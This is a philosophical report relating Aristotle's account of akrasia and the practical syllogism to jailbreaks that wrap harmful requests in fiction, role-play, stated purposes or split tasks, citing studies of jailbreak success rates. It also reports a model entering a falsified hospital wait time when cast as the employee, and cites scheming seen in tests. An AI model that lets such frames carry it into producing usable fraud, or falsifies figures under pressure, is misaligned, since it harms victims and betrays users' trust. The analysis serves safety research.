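# Aristotle's particular premise and jailbreaks that redescribe the situation

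## Practical syllogisms, akrasia and jailbreaks

Akrasia is the Greek word for acting against what one knows or judges to be right. Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, explained it with a pattern that philosophers now call the practical syllogism, in which a general rule and a judgement about the particular case together lead to an act. A person can go wrong over either one. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model (the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to give help that its safety training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks place the request inside a story, a role or a hypothetical rather than arguing against the model's rules, and the model then writes what it would have withheld from someone who asked plainly. The rule seems unchanged, but the model may now classify the request differently, which corresponds to the judgement about the particular case in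 Aristotle's pattern.

### Akrasia and Socrates' denial

*Two Varieties of Akrasia* (Thero, 2024) lists "weakness of will", "moral weakness" and "incontinence" as English names for akrasia. Older translations of Aristotle use "incontinence". For example, a person shows akrasia when they resolve not to eat cake, still think the resolution is a good one, and eat the cake anyway.

Most people believe that we sometimes knowingly take the worse course. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control*, cites Euripides' Medea, who says that she understands the evil she is about to do and that her passion is stronger than her deliberation. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone who knows the better course, and is able to take it, takes the worse. He holds that someone who seems to do so has misjudged what the pleasure in front of him is worth, and acts from ignorance. Aristotle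 reports in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates held this view because he thought it would be strange if a man had knowledge and something else could "drag it about like a slave".

Aristotle objects that Socrates' view contradicts the observed facts, since the person who gives way plainly did not think, before the passion came on, that he ought to act so. Others had already suggested that only opinion gives way, because it is weaker than knowledge. Aristotle answers that some people hold their opinions with as much conviction as others hold what they know, so this suggestion does not solve the puzzle. But he does not reject Socrates' view entirely, and asks what sort of ignorance is involved if the akratic person does act from ignorance.

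In modern philosophy, as Müller points out, akrasia covers any free and intentional action against one's better judgement. Aristotle used the word more narrowly, for a person who acts on appetite against a decision he has reached by deliberating, and who feels the conflict between the two. Nobody has shown that a language model has appetites or feels conflicts, so only the modern sense could plausibly apply to one.

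### The practical syllogism

A practical syllogism has two premises, like an ordinary one, but its conclusion is an act rather than a statement that one accepts. In Aristotle's example, the universal premise, which gives the rule or principle, is "everything sweet ought to be tasted". The particular premise is "this is sweet", a judgement from perception that the present case falls under the rule. Someone who holds both premises must taste the sweet thing at once if nothing prevents them. Müller adds that the universal premise stands for something the agent wants or has decided on. A rule that someone can recite but has no inclination to follow would not count.

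Aristotle says most plainly in Book VI, chapter 8 of the *Ethics* that either half of a practical syllogism can fail without the other. Someone deliberating about what to drink may not know that all heavy water is bad, or may not know that this water is heavy. (By "heavy" he means weighing more than good water, not containing deuterium.) The person drinks the water either way, but correcting the first error requires teaching them that heavy water is bad, while correcting the second requires weighing the water.

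Those are honest mistakes, and nobody would call the drinker weak. In VII.3 Aristotle applies the same division to akrasia. He says a man can have both premises and still act against his knowledge if he uses only the universal one. For example, a man may know that dry food is good for every man, that he is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry, but either not know that this food is of that kind or not use that knowledge. On the most common reading, the akratic person goes wrong over the particular premise, though scholars dispute what he lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia* discusses a rival account.

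Aristotle then complicates his example of the sweet thing. A person holds a universal premise that forbids tasting (Aristotle does not give its wording), but also believes that everything sweet is pleasant and sees that this thing is sweet. The person has an appetite for it and tastes it. The opinion behind the act is true and, Aristotle says, not in itself contrary to the rule; only the appetite is. The food is both sweet and forbidden, and the person acts on whichever description is active at the moment.

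If the two premises together guarantee the act, then when someone fails to act, at least one premise was absent or not in use. If the universal premise is demonstrably present, the problem is probably with the particular. This inference depends on how strong the guarantee is. Müller takes Aristotle to mean it strictly, so that nobody can act against knowledge he is actively using while aware that it applies to his situation. David Charles, whose reading Müller discusses, thinks the text allows a person to put both premises together and still fail to act.

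### How a language model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They run it over an enormous collection of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. At that stage, the model will continue a fraudulent letter as readily as a recipe.

Refusal comes mostly from a later stage, post-training. Developers train the model on sample conversations that show it helping with ordinary requests and refusing harmful ones, adjusting its parameters to make such answers more likely. Then people or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. They prefer refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, because a model that refuses ordinary questions is of little use. Some developers also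 train the model to reason in writing about a stated policy before it answers.

A developer's policy may include the rule "do not help anyone commit fraud", but a model learns the rule largely through examples rather than having it installed as a fixed check. From the same examples, the model has to learn both the rule and which requests fall under it. In Aristotle's terms, it learns the universal premise and the skill of supplying the particular premise at the same time. A model trained mostly on blunt requests for fraud might learn to refuse only blunt requests, and a test made up of such requests would not distinguish it from a model that had learned the general principle.

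The practical syllogism is relevant to jailbreaks that use a frame, which is the story, role, hypothetical or stated purpose that a user places around a request. It has little to do with jailbreaks that add strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader, put the request into code, or bury it under a long run of earlier exchanges. Most frames are innocent. For example, crime novelists need to write swindlers, and bank staff need to learn what a fraud looks like.

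### The fraud request and the hypothesis

Suppose a user asks a model for a message that will trick a pensioner into handing over her savings. The universal premise is "do not help anyone commit fraud", the particular premise is that this is a request to help commit fraud, and the model refuses. The user then asks for a short story in which a character writes such a message, with the message given in full. If the model complies, anyone can copy the message out of the story and send it, and it would work on a real pensioner as well as the one the model refused to write. The user has redescribed the act of helping a swindler as writing fiction, while still asking for the same thing.

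The hypothesis is that the frame changes the particular premise but not the principle. The model still has the principle, in that it refuses plain requests for fraud and answers correctly when asked whether helping a fraudster is wrong. But the premise needed to apply the principle, "this is a request to help commit fraud", has been replaced by "this is a request for a story". As with the sweet thing, the replacement is true, since the user did ask for a story. The user also asked for a usable fraud, however, and the principle applies to the request only under that description.

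*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on language models and Aristotle's idea of character, states the general point in terms of policies, where a policy is whatever takes an agent from a description of its situation to an act. Two agents with identical policies may act differently because one has read the situation correctly and the other has not. The paper also notes that when two agents' errors happen to coincide, their behaviour does not reveal any difference between them. This complicates the study of jailbreaks, because the fraudulent message looks the same whichever premise failed, and a count of successful jailbreaks cannot by itself show which one did.

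It cannot rule out quite different explanations either. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that attacks on language models exploit conflicts between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that developers try to instil. If that happens in the fraud case, the particular premise could be correct. The model would have recognised the request as a request for fraud, but a second universal premise, such as "give users what they ask for", would have outweighed the first.

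Both premises may also be in order and the act still not follow, a possibility Charles finds in Aristotle. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some evidence that this happens in small open models. The study gave each model 248 scenarios twice, in separate calls. One call described the scenario in the third person and asked which option was right, and the other cast the model as the person who had to choose. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency wait was thirty-eight minutes, but a bonus that pays for her job depends on a figure below thirty. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. Cast as Dana, it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 runs. When the bonus and the threat to her job were removed, it no longer entered the false figure in most runs. Across the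 scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model took the option it had judged wrong about one time in five.

The judgement in Dana's case concerned the same situation in which the model then acted, so a missing particular premise is a less natural explanation for its acting against that judgement. However, the model reasoned in writing before it judged, whereas it had to act by naming a letter immediately. When Reblitz-Richardson let it reason about the stakes first, its choices moved back towards its judgement. Perhaps the model never applied the particular premise when it had to answer immediately, which is close to what Aristotle says of the man who has knowledge and is not using it. Not every model shows this gap between judgement and action. Meta's post-training of its Llama 3.1 model produced the gap, but Ai2's post-training of the same underlying model, under the name Tulu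 3, produced none that the study could detect. The scenarios weaken the guarantee on which the inference to the particular depends, at least for some models, but they don't show what a frame does, because nobody in them redescribes anything.

### Akrasia in machines, and what "knows" means

In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) argue that robots cannot suffer from akrasia proper, because only persons have the kind of consciousness it requires. They think robots could, however, have a purely "intellectual" version, a term they take from the philosopher John Pollock. They imagine a military robot that knows it ought not to kill prisoners in revenge and wants to hold its fire, but slips into deciding to shoot.

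*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) applies the word "akrasia" to language models that act against what they "know", and proposes an Akrasia Benchmark. A model answers a simple factual question, then answers it again in other wording, after a stretch of filler text, and under temptation, such as a remark that many people give a different answer. On a bank of 132 questions, Llama 3.1 8B kept 99 to 100 per cent of its correct answers through rewording and filler but only 83 to 88 per cent under temptation. Qwen2.5 7B kept 96 or 97 per cent even under temptation. Yang calls the test preliminary and too easy. It also has little to do with the practical syllogism, since recalling that the capital of France is Paris doesn't involve bringing a case under a rule. It might be better called a test of suggestibility.

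Yang also asked eleven models whether scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, is the best course of action. All eleven rejected it, yet OpenAI and Apollo Research had observed behaviour consistent with scheming in some of the same models during controlled tests. Yang takes this as a strong indication of akrasia. The argument is incomplete, because the answers establish only a universal premise, that one should not scheme. They leave open the particular premise, which is whether the models classed what they were doing in the tests as scheming.

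*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) applies the term to belief. An agent is epistemically akratic when it believes something while also believing that it is not justified in believing it. The paper distinguishes between the information a system contains, which someone examining its internal states could in principle recover, the information that shapes its conclusions, and the information available to its judgements about itself. This distinction is useful for understanding jailbreaks because it applies to refusals as well as conclusions. In this report, "knows" and "recognises" refer to measurements of such information when applied to a language model, and do not imply that the model has a mind.

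A model may therefore contain the information that the message in the story is a usable fraud, in the sense that a researcher can detect it in the model's internal activity, while the process that produces refusals draws on something else. The model's answers to questions about the message are a third, separate measurement. Aristotle gave little weight to this kind of evidence in people, noting that a drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles.

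## What the akratic person fails to know

Aristotle agrees with Socrates that the akratic person lacks knowledge in some sense, but scholars disagree about whether he lacks the particular premise, the conclusion, the link between the premises, or even the rule itself. The answer matters for jailbreaks because each failure would look different inside a language model. Most of the evidence comes from one short chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, VII.3. In *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion*, Moss (2009) finds the chapter so dense that few details of Aristotle's view are certain.

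### The argument of VII.3

Aristotle begins with two senses of "know". A person may have knowledge without using it, or may have it and use it. He thinks it would be strange to act against knowledge that one is using, but not against knowledge that one merely has. Müller gives the example of Vrinda, who decides not to drink at a party because she has to drive afterwards. She gets caught up in a conversation and absent-mindedly pours herself a glass of wine.

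In the dry-food example, the man lacks or isn't using the premise about the food in front of him. But the rule also has a term that applies to the agent, and he can lack or fail to use the premise about himself too. In Müller's second version of the party, Vrinda is using the rule even as she breaks it, because she drinks a glass while arguing fiercely that nobody should drink before driving. She has forgotten that she is the driver. Justin Gosling, whose reading Müller discusses, thinks that akrasia generally works like this, with appetite making the person forget that the decision applies to him. His reading suggests a parallel with role-play, where the user tells the model that it is someone else.

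W. D. Ross, in his English translation, calls the man who fails to recognise the dry food "the incontinent man". Moss points out that the Greek sentence has no such subject, and that Aristotle has not yet mentioned the akratic person in this discussion of ways of knowing. Aristotle may only be illustrating one way people act against what they know.

Aristotle then says that people who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in one sense but not in another. He thinks akratic people are in a similar condition, because anger, sexual desire and other such passions alter the body and even drive some people mad. This condition is worse than absent-mindedness because a drunk man has to sober up, whereas Vrinda only needs a friend to remind her that she is driving. Müller cites a remark in Aristotle's *Physics* that people who are drunk, asleep or ill cannot use the knowledge they still possess.

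Akratic people often say that they are doing wrong, but Aristotle does not accept this as proof that they know it. He compares them to a drunk man reciting verses of Empedocles, to beginners who can string together the phrases of a science they do not yet understand, and to actors. The comparison with actors complicates testing a language model by asking it questions, since a model can write "fraud is wrong", or the opposite, while playing a part.

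To explain what causes the akratic act, Aristotle returns to the practical syllogism and the sweet thing. Most commentators find two rival syllogisms in this passage. Moss reconstructs them roughly as follows, with F standing for whatever the rule forbids:

- Avoid everything that is F. This is F. So avoid this.
- Everything sweet is pleasant. This is sweet. So this is pleasant.

Aristotle does not state the particular premise of the syllogism that forbids the act. The syllogism that invites it concludes only that the thing is pleasant, so appetite must produce the action, and he says that appetite can move each part of the body. He also says that animals cannot be akratic, because they have no universal judgements to act against.

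The chapter's last lines have caused most of the dispute. Aristotle refers the reader to students of nature for an explanation of how the akratic person recovers his knowledge, since they can also explain how a drunk man sobers up. He then says that the "last premise" is an opinion about something perceptible and determines what we do. A person in the grip of passion either lacks this premise or has it only in the way a drunk man has the verses he recites. Socrates is therefore partly right, because passion drags about only perceptual knowledge and not knowledge in the strict sense.

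Müller notes that these passages are hard to fit together. In the rival syllogisms, the premise "this is sweet" is active, and the person is told to avoid the sweet thing, as if he had drawn the conclusion that forbids it. A few lines later, he seems to lack the particular premise. Müller proposes that the syllogisms describe the person just before he gives way, when a self-controlled person would be in the same state, and that the comparison with drunkenness describes him as he acts. On this view, he never chooses to abandon his decision, and the change of state is purely physiological.

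### The missing particular premise

Most scholars take the "last premise" to be the particular premise. This reading fits Aristotle's statement that the last premise concerns something perceptible, and also the dry-food example, if that is a case of akrasia. It also explains why the person does not act on the rule, because someone who puts both premises together must act at once.

Tanaka (1990), in *Knowledge in the Proper Sense*, defends this reading with the example of an apple. The rule is that nobody may taste what belongs to others. Someone who sees the apple as another person's property leaves it alone, and someone who sees it as sweet eats it, though neither judgement is wrong in itself. The akratic person starts by seeing the apple as someone else's, and this judgement controls him while it lasts, but appetite soon replaces it with "this is sweet".

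This reading is the closest to redescription. The apple and the rule stay the same, but the person applies a different true description to the apple. Tanaka thinks that different descriptions occur to different people. At the same bend in a woodland path, a painter sees a view, a mushroom picker sees mushrooms, and a philosopher deep in thought sees only the path. In moral cases, what a person notices depends on character, so someone with the right training sees that the apple belongs to someone else without having to look for that fact. Similarly, post-training would have to teach a model to notice the fraud in a story as well as the story itself.

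Ross thought Aristotle did hold this view in VII.3, but that it was a poor explanation of akrasia. He complained, in a passage that Moss quotes, that it "says nothing of a moral struggle". If the particular premise was never present, or appetite has already suppressed it, the person has no reason to resist this cake. Yet in Book I Aristotle describes the akratic soul as pulling in two directions, like a paralysed limb that moves left when its owner tries to move it right. Ross also objected that the theory explains how someone can act wrongly once the knowledge is gone, but not how the knowledge was lost.

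Müller adds two objections. First, suppose someone has decided not to eat deep-fried food because it is unhealthy, but craves it because deep-frying makes it delicious. The same feature makes the food both attractive and forbidden, so it is hard to explain how he could notice that it is pleasant but miss that it is unhealthy. Second, if he does not know that the food has the forbidden feature, he does not break his rule voluntarily, yet Aristotle holds that akratic acts are voluntary.

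The fraud request from the previous section resembles the deep-fried food example. The same features would make the swindler's message convincing to readers of the story and to a real pensioner. A model that can judge the message convincing therefore seems to have most of what it needs to judge it usable in a real fraud. This gives reason to doubt that a story simply hides the harm, although a model might still fail to make the connection.

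Moss objects that the reading allows only one of Aristotle's two kinds of akratic person. Aristotle distinguishes weak people, who deliberate and then fail to keep to their decision, from impetuous people, who act on passion without deliberating first. If the akratic person never notices that the cake falls under the rule, he never reaches a decision about it, so all akrasia is impetuous.

### Other readings

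Anthony Kenny, Gerasimos Santas and David Charles think that the akratic person has both premises and lacks only the conclusion, "avoid this". Moss traces this interpretation to the medieval commentator Walter Burleigh. It depends partly on the Greek word *protasis*, which can mean either "premise" or "proposition". The last *protasis* of the syllogism is the particular premise if the word means "premise", but the conclusion if it means "proposition". Erginel (2016), in *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics*, accepts the translation "proposition". David Bostock had objected that Aristotle could not use the word for the conclusion of an argument, but Erginel cites a passage in the *Prior Analytics* where, according to Charles and Paolo Crivelli, Aristotle uses it that way.

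The reading also requires that someone can reach the conclusion without acting on it. Many scholars have identified the conclusion with the act itself, because Aristotle says that the act follows at once if nothing prevents it. On that interpretation, only an outside obstacle, such as a locked door, could prevent the act once someone has the premises. Erginel replies that in the next sentence Aristotle uses the same verb for the rule that forbids tasting, which is inside the person, so a contrary appetite could also count as preventing the act. He adds that people often reach a conclusion before it is time to act, and often weigh two incompatible plans. They could do neither if the conclusion were an act.

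Erginel argues that a weak akratic person has the conclusion only as a form of words while he acts, and that an impetuous one never reaches it, so neither sees clearly that he is doing wrong. His main opponents hold that an akratic person can be fully clear-headed, and that Aristotle calls him ignorant only because he fails to act on what he knows. Erginel answers that *agnoia*, Aristotle's word for ignorance, appears 23 times in the *Ethics* and always implies some defect of understanding. Aristotle also compares the akratic person to people who are asleep, mad or drunk, which would be an odd way to describe someone with a clear head.

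He replies to Ross that the struggle need not happen during the act. The passages about inner conflict describe people of akratic character, who remain akratic between lapses. A man on a strict diet may struggle over a slice of chocolate cake, lose his grasp of why he should refuse it, eat it without a struggle, and regret it afterwards. This removes the contradiction with Book I but does not explain how the man lost his grasp.

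According to Müller, Charles thinks that the akratic person draws the right conclusion but holds it in an "off-color" way that does not move him to act. Müller objects that this describes the person's general condition better than it explains a particular lapse, because the akratic person's knowledge is presumably off-color all the time, yet he doesn't always give in.

H. H. Joachim and Terence Irwin think the akratic person has all the information but does not put it together. Aristotle's statement that the two premises have to result in a single opinion before anyone acts on them can support this reading. The reading is also compatible with "this is sweet" being active, because the person may join that premise to "everything sweet is pleasant" and not to the rule. Müller finds this selective use hard to explain in someone who is attending to all the premises at once.

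Norman Dahl thinks the akratic person knows what he should do but has not integrated the knowledge into his character. The best evidence for this is Aristotle's remark that beginners in a science need time for what they learn to become part of them. Moss thinks John McDowell and David Wiggins hold versions of the same view. According to McDowell, grasping the particular premise involves picking out a fact as what matters about the situation, not just being aware of it. Someone could see that this is his third slice of cake and still give the fact no importance. Moss replies that Aristotle mentions the beginners only to show that people can say words without knowledge. The akratic person's trouble comes from a passion, not from being new to the subject.

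Martin Pickavé and Jennifer Whiting locate the failure in the universal premise. They think appetite temporarily makes the person forget his decision. They rely on the closing lines about Socrates, which, as Moss concedes, seem in the Greek to mean that the universal knowledge is absent. Most interpreters resist this reading, and many change a word in the text, because Aristotle has just said that the missing item concerns something perceptible. Müller objects that a person who has forgotten his decision is forgetful or fickle, and does not act against the decision as akrasia requires.

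VII.3 may not explain akrasia at all. Aristotle may want only to show, against Socrates, that people can act against what they know in some sense of "know", and may use the syllogisms to set out the structure of that knowledge. Sarah Broadie similarly thinks that "ignorance" describes the failure to do what one judges best, rather than the cause of that failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for any view on which the ignorance is just the failure to act. Aristotle says that the person later regains his knowledge, but he cannot regain an act he never performed. He can only regain his recognition that what he did was wrong, so he must have lost some of that recognition when he acted.

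### Moss on akrasia as illusion

Moss tries to preserve both the akratic person's ignorance and his struggle. She starts from Aristotle's *On the Soul*, where action requires a desire together with some way of finding a thing good. When a person judges by intellect that a thing is good, he has a rational desire for it. But a thing can also appear good to him through *phantasia*, a capacity close to perception that humans share with other animals. He then has an appetite for it, whether or not he judges it good.

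Appearances of this kind can conflict with belief. Aristotle's example is the sun, which appears a foot wide to people who believe it is larger than the inhabited earth. Moss compares the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length. She argues that temptation has the same structure. A cake may still appear pleasant and good "without qualification" to someone who judges that she should not eat it, because the appearance leaves out the later consequences.

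People do not normally act on an appearance they know to be false. Aristotle's *On Dreams* describes feverish people who see cracks in a wall as animals. They realise the animals are not real if the fever is mild, but move as though the animals were there if it is severe. Strong emotions have a similar effect, so a frightened coward takes a stranger for an enemy on the slightest resemblance. Moss says that in these cases a bodily condition has stopped the intellect from noticing false appearances and contradicting them, which is one of its main functions.

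She then applies this to a woman considering a third helping of cake. The woman has reasoned that she should refuse it, and she wants to. But the cake also appears good to her, and she has an appetite for it. For a while these desires compete. Then the appetite, which is a bodily condition like a fever, impairs her ability to recognise that the cake only appears good. Her desire to refuse depended on that recognition and disappears with it, which leaves the appetite unopposed. She eats the cake without ever coming to believe that she ought to. Someone who did believe it would be self-indulgent, in Aristotle's terms, rather than akratic. Once the appetite fades, she again knows that she should have refused.

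This answers both of Ross's complaints. The woman struggles as long as she has her knowledge, and Moss can explain how she loses it. Appetite overcomes the opposing desire by removing the judgement that desire depends on, not by being stronger.

Moss thinks the conclusion fits better than the particular premise as the part of the syllogism the woman loses, though not decisively. On her reading, the lost part must contradict the false appearance, as the conclusion "avoid this" plainly does. A particular premise would do so only if it were evaluative, such as "this is one too many" or "this is unwholesome". "This is sweet" would not qualify, since nobody has to forget that a cake is sweet to want it. Moss finds the evaluative version philosophically attractive but poorly supported by the text, because Aristotle names no such term.

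Moss's account fits VII.3 imperfectly. The chapter hardly mentions phantasia, and the inviting syllogism looks like reasoning, which the woman should also lose if passion disables the intellect. Moss answers that appetite can still use what reasoning has already supplied, as a child can look for a cake his father mentioned even after the father has fallen asleep. Alternatively, passion may disable only the ability to contradict false appearances and leave other beliefs intact. Müller thinks that all of reason stops working, but he denies that this takes an especially strong appetite, just as even a mild storm can sink a boat with a negligent crew.

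Moss also concedes that the comparison with illusions is weak in one respect, because an appearance of goodness attracts people in a way that cracks in a wall do not. Perhaps, then, people can act on such an appearance even when they know it is false. Her account does not cover calm lapses, such as that of J. L. Austin's diner, who takes more than his share of the ice cream, but she thinks Aristotle was not trying to explain those.

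Moss's explanation relies on a bodily passion, which does not carry over to language models, but the structure of the explanation might. The framed fraud request is a story, but it is false that it is only a story, much as it is false that the third helping is good without qualification. To resist the frame, a model would need some process that supplied the missing qualification, that the story contains a usable fraud. To succeed, the frame would have to create the misleading appearance and also keep the model from correcting it. Fear does both to Aristotle's coward, but experiments would have to test whether a story does both to a model.

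### Four predictions for a jailbroken model

Two measurements of a model's internal activity can help compare these readings with evidence from models. *Harm recognition* is a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The *refusal signal* precedes a refusal and can cause it. If the particular premise is missing, both signals should fall under the frame. If the model has the premises but does not reach the conclusion, harm recognition should stay high while the refusal signal falls. That result would also fit a failure to combine the premises or to integrate the knowledge, so these measurements cannot distinguish between those readings. Broadie's reading yields no prediction because it does not specify a cause of the failure.

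High harm recognition would not prove that the particular premise is intact. The signal might reflect a judgement about the content, such as "this message would work as a fraud", when the rule needs a judgement about the act, such as "by writing this I help a fraud". A model might make the first judgement without the second. On Moss's account, the akratic person has knowledge and then loses it, so a model that resembled her akratic woman might recognise the harm while reading the request and lose that recognition before answering. If the model never recognised the harm, it would be more like the person in Book III who acts in ignorance of the circumstances.

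VII.3 offers little support for the idea that a rival rule defeats the first one, because only appetite opposes the rule in that chapter. But Millière's conflict between norms remains a serious possibility for language models. A rival rule might also suppress the refusal signal, so researchers would have to vary that rule's strength to detect the conflict.

The table is this report's own inference. None of the scholars it names was writing about language models.

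| Prediction | Nearest reading of Aristotle | What researchers should find under the frame | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition falls | The particular premise is missing or idle (the majority reading) | Harm recognition and the refusal signal both fall, and restoring recognition restores refusal | Harm recognition stays as high as it is for the plain request |
| Recognition stays but the refusal signal falls | The conclusion is missing (Kenny, Santas, Charles), the premises are not combined (Joachim, Irwin), or the knowledge is not integrated (Dahl) | The model still separates the request from harmless ones, but the signal that leads to refusal is weak | The two signals fall together, or neither falls |
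| A rival rule wins | None in VII.3, though it resembles the open struggle that Ross missed there | Harm recognition stays, and compliance rises or falls with the weight given to the rival rule, even when the description of the request does not change | Changing the weight of the rival rule makes no difference |
| The principle itself changes | The universal premise fails (Pickavé and Whiting) | The model also grants plain requests for fraud while the frame is in place | The model still refuses a plain request for fraud made within the same conversation |

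## How fiction, role-play and stated purposes redescribe a request

A story, an assumed role and a claimed profession change different parts of the particular premise, though the predictions in the table don't distinguish between frames. Some frames only relabel the request, while others add claims that would matter if true.

### Admitting the act and denying its name

Aristotle observes in the *Rhetoric*, his treatise on persuasive speech, that a defendant will often admit an act but reject the prosecutor's description of it (Book I, chapter 13). He may say that he took something but did not steal it, or that he communicated with the enemy but did not commit treason.

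Names like "theft" imply a purpose as well as an act. Taking something without the owner's knowledge is theft only if the taker means to keep it and to injure the owner. A defendant can deny that purpose, or he can deny a fact about the object. A thief can deny sacrilege by saying that what he stole was not consecrated, and a man who has encroached on land can deny that it belonged to the state. The defendant may be right, so a court has to know what theft or sacrilege is and also find out what he intended or who owned the land.

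Aristotle also describes the opposite error, which is applying a rule to a case it wasn't meant to cover. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, so a man who strikes someone while wearing a ring may be guilty under the wording of a law about wounding with weapons. Under equity, which makes up for such defects in written law, he is innocent. A model that refused to write any story with a swindler in it would make the same mistake as a judge who convicted the man with the ring.

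A user who presents a request as fiction or role-play, or states a purpose for it, argues like a defendant who denies that his act was fraud without disputing that fraud is wrong. Unlike a court, the model has to decide before the act, and it usually has no way to investigate.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. In a passage from her book *Intention*, reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man saws an oak plank that belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act, but if the man doesn't know the plank is Smith's, he does it intentionally only under the first description.

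By the same reasoning, when a model puts a working scam message into a story, the text is both a story and a fraud. The defendant in the *Rhetoric* may know all the facts and dispute only what his act should be called, whereas the man with the saw is missing a fact. A jailbroken model could be in either position, depending partly on how the request is framed.

### Four kinds of frame

Researchers usually sort jailbreaks by technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts the techniques found in 1,364 conversations into seven families. In these conversations, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. One family contains role-play, fiction and "benign context framing", such as presenting a request as academic research. Appeals to authority belong to a second family and task splitting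 to a third. Sorting frames by what they change in the particular premise is more useful for a comparison with Aristotle.

Fiction and hypotheticals change what the text appears to be. In a story, the message to the pensioner becomes a line of dialogue that only a character receives. A hypothetical asks about an act that nobody is supposedly committing. However, anyone who explains how a fraud would work has also explained how to attempt it.

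In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as someone else, such as a criminal or an AI without restrictions, and the words then seem to belong to that character. Some users also give the character its own rules, which may change the principle as well as the apparent speaker. But people can still use a harmful answer given in character, just as anyone can take what is inside a real safe that an actor opens while playing a burglar.

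A stated purpose or a claim of authority changes the reason for the request. The user might say that he trains bank staff or has permission to test a company's defences. Purpose matters here for the same reason it matters in theft, since writing a sample fraud for a training course is a different act from helping a swindler. Giarrusso and colleagues use a separate family for claims that the model is running in a privileged mode or that someone has already freed it from its restrictions. These are also claims of fact, but about the model's situation rather than the user's.

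A user can split a forbidden task into separate requests without misdescribing any of them. A forger could similarly order paper from one craftsman and a seal from another, and neither would be wrong about his own work. The rule applies to the whole task, which no single request shows. Aristotle says that equity considers "the whole story" rather than this or that detail. A model can do that if all the requests arrive in one conversation, but not if the user spreads them over several conversations that it cannot connect.

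Users often mix these frames. Role-play was the technique the students most often combined with others, and benign context framing was the one they most often used alone. Conversations that used the family containing both techniques succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for conversations with no technique. These rates show little about any single frame, because most conversations combined several techniques and Minerva-7B is much weaker than the leading models.

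The study also tested whether a classification of jailbreak techniques helps a model to detect them. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. It identified 65.9 per cent of them as jailbreak attempts without help, and 78.0 per cent when its instructions included the classification. So in some conversations GPT-5 could understand the request but needed to be told what kind of technique to look for. The test included no innocent conversations, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would mistake a real novelist's request for a jailbreak.

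### The agent term and the object term

In the dry-food example (1147a4–7), Aristotle distinguishes a universal term that applies to the agent ("man") from one that applies to the object ("dry food"). This distinction suggests another way to compare frames.

A model's rule might similarly be "no AI assistant may help anyone commit fraud". Applying it requires two judgements, "I am an AI assistant" and "this is help with a fraud". Role-play affects the first by having the model write as someone who is not an assistant. Fiction affects the second, as does a stated purpose, which changes what the help is for. This parallel is this report's inference, as Aristotle was not discussing stories or roles.

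Aristotle seems to have thought the agent term was safe from error. In Book III, he says that only a madman could be ignorant of who is acting, "for how could he not know himself?" On Gosling's reading, akrasia requires only a milder failure, such as Vrinda forgetting that she is the driver.

The agent term may be less secure in a language model. Before post-training, a model learns to continue text by all kinds of speakers, and post-training only makes the assistant the most likely one. A user who specifies a different speaker is asking for something the model was trained extensively to do. But the assistant's rule still applies when it plays a role, because the accurate description is "I am an AI assistant playing a swindler".

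If the parallel holds, role-play and fiction should need different remedies. Reminding the model that it is still an assistant should help against role-play but do little against fiction, because the model is already writing the story as an assistant. Asking what effects the text could have outside the story should help more against fiction.

### Claims of fact and changes of genre

A user who says he investigates fraud may be telling the truth, and whether he is affects what is likely to happen to the message. If he instead asks for the message to be written as a story, he makes no such claim, and the message is as usable as before.

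Many requests both ask for fiction and state a purpose, as when a user says she is a novelist and asks for a scam message for her book. If she is telling the truth, she is unlikely to send the message to a pensioner. This reassurance comes from her purpose rather than the genre, and it is incomplete because a swindler could copy the message from the novel.

A model that applied its rule to what a text can do would therefore give the same answer when only the genre changed. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It took harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark and used a language model to rewrite them in literary and scholarly forms, such as a tale, a memoir or a theological debate. Each rewritten prompt kept the harmful goal but set a task of interpretation that would produce the harmful instructions if completed.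 None of the forms depended on a claim about who the user was.

Across 31 models from 11 developers, 3.84 per cent of the original requests succeeded, compared with about 55 per cent of the rewritten ones. A request counted as successful if at least two of three other models classified the answer as harmful. The theological debates succeeded most often, at 64.68 per cent, and the memoirs least often, at 36.83 per cent. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to the rewritten requests least often, at 16.73 per cent, while several other developers' models did so more than 65 per cent of the time.

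These results show that many models' refusals depend heavily on the form of a request. They are weaker evidence about fiction itself, because the rewriting also made the requests obscure and gave the models a demanding intellectual task. Galisai and colleagues designed the prompts to exploit two weaknesses. Unfamiliar wording makes a request unlike the examples in safety training, which would be a failure over the particular premise. Having to interpret the text gives the model a competing objective, which is closer to a rival rule. The success rates don't show how much each weakness contributed.

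Obscurity probably isn't the whole explanation, since a model that spells out harmful instructions in plain modern language has extracted them from the text by the time it finishes. But it may not have classified them as harmful. A better test of genre's effect would put the same request, in the same ordinary words, inside a simple story.

### Deceived models and tempted models

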